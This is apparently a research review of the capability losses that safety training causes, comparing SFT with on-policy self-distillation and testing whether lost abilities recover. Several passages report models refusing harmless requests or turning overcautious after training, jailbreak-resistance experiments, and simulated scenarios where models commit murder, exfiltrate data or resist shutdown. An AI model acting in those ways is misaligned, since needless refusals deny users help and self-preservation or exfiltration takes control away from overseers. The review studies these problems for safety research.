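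and trains the student to reduce it. Averaged over the student's own choices of token, δₜ is the KL divergence from the student's next-token distribution to the teacher's.

Suppose the user wrongly suggests C. The student gives C a probability of 60%, while the teacher, which has not seen the suggestion, gives it 5%. If the student writes C, δₜ is log(0.60/0.05), or 2.48, and the update makes C less likely. This is on-policy self-distillation, except that the teacher has less information than the student. Because the teacher has no solution to rely on, this training avoids one cause of the damage to reasoning seen in earlier self-distillation experiments.

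When two models differ on safety, their predictions usually differ most near the start of a response. Fu and colleagues compared a base model with a copy instructed to be safe and found that the gap between their predictions peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. Per-token scores therefore have most of their effect on these early tokens, whereas SFT on a fixed refusal weights all tokens equally.

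In the sycophancy experiment, Han and colleagues compared this method with SFT on responses that the starting model generated once from the clean prompts. All three models had reasoning mode on. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose a wrong answer when the user suggested it.

| Model | Before training | Own fixed responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
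| Nemotron-30B | 13.3 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

Fresh responses worked better on every model. On gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, fixed responses also lowered scores on GPQA Diamond, IFEval and MATH-500 by 15 to 35 points, while fresh ones kept all three within about 7 points of the original model's scores. The smaller loss is good evidence for resampling because the model also learned more from the fresh responses. The paper describes no comparable loss on the other two models.

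The fixed data was also less varied than the fresh data. The researchers generated one response per question, always taking the most likely next token. Questions appeared with several wrong suggestions, so the same response could be the target for several examples. The fresh method drew four varied responses to each prompt, so some of its advantage may come from variety. The researchers could test this by making the fixed data from several random responses per prompt, drawn from the starting model before training.

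Training on an earlier version of the fixed gpt-oss data caused a complete collapse. Some responses had reached the length limit before the model finished reasoning, and the program that prepared the data saved them without marking any of the text as reasoning. SFT then taught the model to skip its reasoning. Removing those examples left 12,266 of the original 14,222, and the loss of 15 to 35 points comes from training on the cleaned data. A model's own text can therefore do serious damage if the training file doesn't preserve its usual format.

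### Larger losses after jailbreak training

The jailbreak experiment used only 100 harmful requests, each with a disguised version. Before training, about a third of the disguised test requests succeeded. Both methods reduced this to 4% or less. Han and colleagues also tested an attacker that adapts to each model, but the paper gives conflicting figures for that test. The table gives accuracy in percent.

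| Model | Training responses | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 40.9 | 89.2 | 84.3 |
| | Own, fixed | 39.4 | 87.6 | 45.3 |
| | Fresh | 43.4 | 88.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 57.1 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| | Own, fixed | 16.7 | 57.4 | 76.9 |
| | Fresh | 37.9 | 59.2 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 62.6 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| | Own, fixed | 3.5 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
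| | Fresh | 57.6 | 88.4 | 62.1 |

Training on fixed responses nearly destroyed gpt-oss's performance, while training on fresh ones preserved most of it. But even with fresh responses, Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on GPQA Diamond and almost 22 on MATH-500, and Qwen3-4B lost 16 on IFEval, so the "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title does not describe all the fresh-response results. In four of the nine comparisons, fixed and fresh responses gave scores within about 4 points of each other.

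The GPQA Diamond score of 3.5% is far below chance, so gpt-oss probably gave no valid answer to most questions. It may have refused them, since Han and colleagues found that it refused far more harmless requests after training on fixed responses. The model became less useful to users, but the score doesn't show that it lost scientific knowledge.

SFT on fixed responses also used ten times the fresh method's learning rate on all three models. For gpt-oss, it made roughly 110 updates, while the fresh method made fewer than 20. Because the learning rate strongly affected SFT in Joshi and colleagues' reruns, the jailbreak results are weak evidence of how much resampling would reduce gpt-oss's capability loss if both methods used equally gentle settings.

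A third experiment suggests that the learning rate may not be the full explanation. Han and colleagues trained models to mention relevant safety facts, for example that whole cherry tomatoes are dangerous for a 20-month-old. Only the teacher had the fact in its prompt. On two of the three models, the fresh method now had the higher learning rate, again by a factor of ten, yet it preserved capabilities about as well as SFT on fixed responses. Fixed responses also did little harm. They mostly offered help along with a warning, so training on them was less likely to make the models refuse everything.

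### Why the two papers judge fixed responses differently

Irpan and colleagues recommend training on responses that the starting model generated once. Han and colleagues consider training on such fixed responses the weaker method and recommend resampling. These conclusions are partly compatible, because the first paper compares a model's own fixed responses with an older model's, while the second compares them with fresh ones. But the losses from fixed responses also differed greatly. After sycophancy training, Flash lost 1 point on MMLU, while gpt-oss lost at least 15 points on every test.

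Reasoning mode is one likely cause. Irpan's group ran Flash without it, so the fixed responses couldn't disturb a long chain of reasoning. In Han's jailbreak data, a training example for a reasoning model could be a brief thought that the request is dangerous, followed by a refusal. Repeating such examples may teach the model to think briefly about everything, as training on short outside refusals appeared to do to s1.1. The results for the three models fit this explanation. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which doesn't use a separate reasoning mode, kept nearly all its ability in science and mathematics, while the two reasoning models lost much of theirs.

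The benchmarks also differ. Irpan and colleagues measured capability with MMLU, which is multiple-choice, as was the sycophancy data. Their models could have become worse at writing longer mathematical solutions or following instructions without any change in the score. After Han trained Qwen3-4B on fixed responses to jailbreaks, it lost 1.5 points on the multiple-choice GPQA Diamond but 39 on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

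Finally, Irpan's group used gentler training than Han's. It chose the learning rate partly to preserve helpfulness, went through the data once and changed only the weights in the attention layers. Its jailbreak runs had at least 830 examples, while Han's group repeated 100 examples five to nine times. Han and colleagues report one setting for each run and do not describe a similar search for settings that would protect capabilities.

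Studies with more closely matched settings find smaller differences between fixed and fresh responses. Fu and colleagues found a 3-point average advantage for fresh responses in runs with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. Liu and colleagues found that average reasoning scores for fixed responses and plain on-policy self-distillation differed by at most a quarter of a point on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. Resampling may therefore help most when the settings or data would make SFT fail badly. Running both methods on gpt-oss, with the learning rate tuned separately for each, would test this directly.

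### Training on a written constitution

The same approach can teach broader principles if the teacher copy's prompt contains a constitution, a document describing how the model should behave. *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (2026) found that the plain version made models give short, overcautious answers, even though they trained on fresh responses. The constitution made the teacher more conservative, and using the KL divergence from student to teacher strengthened the effect.

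The paper proposes first recalibrating the teacher with a round of SFT. In tests on three models that handle both text and images, this improved safety and helpfulness over the other methods and reduced the loss in general reasoning. *Dense, on-policy, or both?* (2026), a study by the vendor Baseten, compares SFT, RL and self-distillation for training on a constitution, but it reports no general capability scores, so it provides no evidence about the alignment tax.

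## Lost ability or changed style: what another model's text damages

A drop on a benchmark, such as gpt-oss-20b's fall to below chance on GPQA Diamond after jailbreak training, can have two causes. Training may erase an ability, so that the model would have to learn it again. Or it may leave the ability unused, so that a different prompt or a little further training brings it back. Users lose out in both cases, but an unused ability is much easier to restore. If outside text mainly changes how a model approaches a problem, the model's own text might do less harm because it follows the model's usual approach and so should leave its abilities in use.

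### Forgetting as a wrong guess about the task

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, a 2024 paper, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that fine-tuning makes a model more inclined to use its newest skills without removing the older ones. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, write a similar idea as a sum over the abilities c that a model might use:

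P(response | prompt) = Σ P(response | c) × P(c | prompt)

Suppose a model gets 80% of translations right when it recognises that the task is translation, and none otherwise. If it recognises the task 95% of the time, it scores 76%. If training on summaries cuts recognition to 40%, the score falls to 32%, although the model can translate as well as before. A prompt that made the task unmistakable would restore the score.

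Kotha's group tested the hypothesis on synthetic data and small networks. Sun, Yang and colleagues looked for the same effect in models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters that had learned a series of language tasks. When asked to judge whether one sentence follows from another, one model replied "Health and Wellness", a label from a later task of sorting questions by topic.

The researchers then searched for a meaningless string of tokens that, when added to each prompt, led the models to answer more than 90% of a sample of forgotten questions correctly. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the models could still do the tasks, because the researchers tuned the string to produce the correct answer or the opening of a good explanation, and such tasks have only two or three possible answers. Such a string might push a model to the right label even if the model could no longer do the task.

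### Facts that come back

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test with invented facts. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 fictitious people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on data about 20,000 new ones. Accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of this new training.

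To find out whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained it on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. The halves did not overlap, so the retraining could not supply the missing answers. Accuracy on the untouched half was still about 96% after all the training on new people. They call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", meaning the ability to apply knowledge to a particular kind of question, rather than alignment with a developer's rules.

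Safety behaviour showed a similar pattern. Ten examples that recast Llama 2 7B Chat as an obedient agent cut its resistance to harmful requests from 100% to zero. Ten refusals written by the model's earlier version restored it to about 99%. The model could have relearned to refuse from those ten examples, because they demonstrated the behaviour being tested. The biography experiment rules out relearning as an explanation for its own results.

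Both kinds of loss can occur in a single run. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on two sets of invented facts, then on new facts whose answers overlapped with only one set. Recall of the set with no overlap collapsed, partly returned while the model was still training only on new facts, and then slowly declined.

The collapse happens because the new facts all push the model towards the same group of answers. This shifts its internal representations of the old facts in the same direction, so the model gives the new answers, but those representations remain distinct from one another. Subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse. The slow decline remained because it comes from small changes that differ from fact to fact.

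Palit and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on new facts. Removing the largest direction of change from each weight matrix's update restored most of the real-world facts that the model had stopped recalling. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. In the smaller model, a higher learning rate made the initial collapse deeper, so some of the forgetting that gentler settings prevent may be recoverable anyway.

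### Training on another model's chat answers

The alignment tax often falls on reasoning, which is harder to check than facts. In May 2026, researchers tested how training on another model's ordinary chat answers affects a model's reasoning. They used LoRA to train student models on a teacher model's answers to requests from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. The students included Qwen models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, a 70-billion-parameter Llama and DeepSeek-V3.1.

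The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU. Depending on the pair of models, some lost a great deal on MATH-500 and olympiad problems, with larger losses on the harder levels of MATH-500. An evaluation that relied on MMLU would have missed most of this damage. An MMLU answer in this test was a single token, while an olympiad problem can take a long chain of reasoning.

Alpaca contains a few simple mathematics problems, but removing them made no difference, so the students had not just copied bad mathematics. Each benchmark had only 200 problems, so small differences between pairs of models could be due to chance, but the largest losses are much too large to be explained that way.

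### Four explanations for the loss

Qwen models lost ability even after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which were stronger than the students, so imitating a weaker teacher can't explain every loss. Across all teacher-student pairs, a line fitted to the results predicted a substantial loss even when teacher and student were equally capable. Weaker teachers tended to cause larger losses, but the Llama models accounted for most of that pattern. Without them, the correlation was 0.39.

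The researchers also considered whether the damage comes from text that surprises the student, but the perplexity of the teacher's answers correlated only weakly with the loss. They then trained the student on lists of three-digit numbers that the teacher had continued. These lists surprised the student more than the chat answers did, but they did much less harm.

Training on another model's text can lower a student's test performance without removing its ability to solve the problems. The researchers trained a student on its own answers under a "mode A" label and on the teacher's answers under a "mode B" label. The student then did well on test problems labelled A and badly on those labelled B. If the teacher's text had simply added noise to the weights, the student should have done badly under both labels. The self-written half of the data may have helped to preserve the ability, as rehearsal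 does, so this is weaker evidence about students that train on outside text alone.

The researchers favour a fourth explanation, that the student adopts the teacher's style of reasoning but uses it badly. Style here means the steps, checks, phrases and notation that a model habitually uses. Qwen models, for example, wrote mathematics in LaTeX and markdown until they were trained on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. A model that learned to solve problems in one style through RL may solve fewer of them in another.

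Several results support this explanation:

- A little training on chat answers that the student had written before it met the teacher usually restored its scores quickly, although those answers had nothing to do with the benchmarks.
- Starting a response with some of the original Qwen's text improved the trained Qwen much faster than it improved Llama models. Such an opening can give away part of a solution, but the Llama models received the same help.
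- Two Qwen3 models lost less when they trained with reasoning mode off and the researchers turned it on for the test. Kaur and colleagues saw the same with self-distillation.
- Some students lost less when the training prompt already contained ten of the teacher's answers, perhaps because the prompt then accounted for the style. This worked for Qwen 235B and DeepSeek but much less well for Qwen 4B and Llama 70B. Ten answers from Qwen 30B in the prompt never helped.

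The differences in style that do damage seem to go deeper than tone of voice. The researchers told students to talk like pirates, then trained them on the results without that instruction. The students' scores fell little except on IFEval, which directly penalises some effects of pirate speech. When Qwen answers as a pirate, it probably still follows its usual steps. *Talking to Yourself* attributes much forgetting to templates, punctuation and phrasing, but this result suggests that such surface features do less damage than unfamiliar habits of reasoning.

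### Losses that did not fully come back

Some evidence fits less well with the idea that the ability is intact. If a student merely used an ability less often, repeated attempts should reveal it. A model whose chance of solving a problem falls from 50% to 10% still has a 99.9% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. In the May experiments, the gap between trained and original models on olympiad problems narrowed as attempts increased but had not closed at 64, so the trained models' chance of success must have fallen close to zero on some problems.

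RL should also restore an unused ability, since it rewards whichever style works. GRPO on olympiad problems did so for some students, but not consistently. The researchers thought better settings might have recovered more.

LoRA limits how much a model can change, so it may favour shallow damage. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the Qwen students again recovered after training on their own earlier answers, but Llama 70B remained partly impaired. Its losses also appeared in both modes. The researchers suggest that the model could not easily distinguish its own answers from those of its teacher, a smaller Llama.

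### The same content from different writers

In the experiments on rewording safety data, no second model reworded the same text for comparison. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) ran this kind of comparison as a follow-up to the May experiments. They used GPT-4.1's answers to teach Qwen3.5-4B either concern for animal welfare or a wish to avoid shutdown. Before training, either Qwen3.5-4B or another model rewrote the answers.

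The student scored about 73% on GPQA Diamond before training. It scored 67% to 69% after training on its own rewrites, and about the same after training on rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from a related family. Training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 lowered the score to between 57% and 60%. The student also learned both traits more strongly from GPT-4.1's rewrites than from its own, so the runs were not matched for how well it learned the traits.

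The loss was larger in a more realistic setting. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on nearly 10,000 answers in which Claude Opus reasoned from a philosophy of impermanence. They wanted to make the model less likely to harm people or protect itself in simulated scenarios. The rate of harmful actions is the average of the rates of murder and exfiltration, which means moving data out without permission. All figures are percentages.

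| Training data | GPQA Diamond | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 40–46 |
| Opus's answers | 48 | 2–3 |
| Opus's answers, most surprising 5% of tokens ignored | 63 | 4 |
| Qwen's own answers on the same philosophy | 61 | 12 |
| Opus's answers mixed with Qwen's answers to general requests | 69 | 4 |
| Opus's answers first, Qwen's general answers afterwards | 71 | 41 |

Training only on self-written data lowered the model's score by 9 points and taught the behaviour less well than Opus's answers did. The mixture did better on both measures, so the model's own text was most useful here for preserving its usual reasoning, while the outside text taught the new behaviour. When Sonnet answered the same general requests in a control run, the trained model scored only 39% on GPQA, so general practice was not enough by itself.

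Ignoring the most surprising tokens recovered most of the loss, which seems to contradict the May finding that surprise matters little. Both results could be right if surprising tokens do harm mainly when they convey habits of reasoning, as words in an explanation do, but not when they are random digits.

The effect also depends on the benchmark. In the animal-welfare experiment, MMLU scores didn't clearly depend on which model had rewritten the answers, and MATH scores fell by a similar amount whichever model was used. The largest losses in the May experiments were in mathematics, so GPQA alone can't establish which kinds of reasoning are at risk.

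### Unfinished answers and missing reasoning

Unfinished answers can account for part of a capability loss. When de la Fuente and Conmy trained all of Qwen3-32B's weights on Opus's answers, the model gave a final answer to about 71% of GPQA questions, compared with 98% before. A longer length limit would not have helped, because the unfinished responses were not progressing toward an answer.

The trained model left some answers unfinished, and its accuracy also fell on the questions it did finish. It got 50.5% of all questions right, which is about 71% of those it finished and close to the original model's 70%. But the finished questions were the easier ones, and the original model did better on that same set.

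Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, separate how often a model reasons from how accurate it is when it does. They trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry answers with the reasoning section left empty. The model's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 80%. It wrote complete reasoning for only 60% of the problems but was right on 98% of those, which implies about 53% on the rest. Most of the loss came from skipping the reasoning. On chemistry, the model stopped reasoning entirely while its accuracy rose, so scoring only the final answers would have hidden the change.

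Leaving the empty reasoning space out of the loss preserved most of Qwen3-8B's reasoning on GSM8K. Training on reasoning written by GPT-5 mini also worked well for that model, so text from another model does not always disrupt a student model's usual behavior. But training Olmo-3-7B on the same text cut the share of GSM8K problems where it produced complete reasoning to 22%.

### Testing whether an ability is recoverable

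The choice of recovery test can reverse the conclusion. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct mathematics solutions. One version saw 579 solutions about eight times each, and another saw 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95% of test problems. After 20 harsh updates on unrelated instructions, the first version solved 59% and the second still solved 95%. Sheikh then tried to close this gap in four ways:

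| Attempted repair | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Adding "Wait" whenever the model stopped early | 41% |
| Preventing the model from ending its turn before it finished reasoning | 43% |
| Five updates on the starting model's mathematics solutions | 98% |
| Twenty updates on its reasoning about everyday requests | 98% |

The first two results met the criterion Sheikh had set in advance for calling the ability lost, but the training results contradicted that conclusion. The last row matters most, because the data contained almost no mathematics and so could hardly have retaught it. The undamaged version barely changed after the mathematics training, which shows that the training restored ability rather than adding it.

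A third version was trained on the same 579 problems just as often, but with a new solution from the starting model each time, and it lost nothing. Repeating the same solutions can therefore make a skill fragile even when all the text comes from the same frozen model. This may help explain why Chen and colleagues' models forgot so much when trained repeatedly on a few of their own answers. But Sheikh measured whether a trained skill survived later training, while Chen's group measured damage to other skills.

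Work on unlearning, the deliberate removal of material from a model, also supports testing for lost abilities by retraining rather than prompting. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) call a loss reversible if brief retraining, on no more data than they removed, returns performance almost to its original level. In badly damaged models, retraining restored abilities that prompts and worked examples could not. Other models still performed poorly after retraining, so some losses are much harder to reverse.

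Retraining can also make a lost ability look as if it survived, because it can teach the ability afresh. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) controls for this by comparing how fast a model relearns removed material with how fast a model trained without that material learns it. Some models relearned faster after seeing only five examples, which suggests that traces of the material remained.

A developer could apply the same ideas to an alignment tax:

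1. Before alignment training, have the starting model answer a few hundred general requests with its usual reasoning, and remove anything related to the benchmark.
2. After alignment training, train a copy of the aligned model on those answers for a small number of updates fixed in advance.
3. Give the starting model the same extra training, as a control.
4. Test both again, and calculate the share of the loss recovered.

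If A is the score after alignment, R the score after recovery training and C the control's score, that share is

(R − A) / (C − A)

A share near 1 means that almost all of the ability was still present but unused. A low share is harder to interpret, because the ability may be gone or the recovery training may have been too short. The loss must also be well above the benchmark's noise, because a small difference between C and A makes the ratio unstable.

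### Recovery can undo the alignment

Training to recover lost capability can also remove the aligned behaviour that caused the loss. In the Qwen3-32B experiment, training the model on its own general answers after training it on Opus's restored its GPQA score, but also returned the rate of harmful actions to 41%, about where it had started.

De la Fuente and Conmy saw the same loss in two publicly released versions of the model when they trained both on the model's own general answers. The version aligned only with SFT lost up to 88% of its improvement in behaviour, and the version that had first trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy lost up to 39%. Each figure comes from a single run. A developer who restores capability after alignment therefore has to repeat the safety tests, including a check for needless refusals, before concluding that the lost capability has been recovered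 without undoing the alignment.
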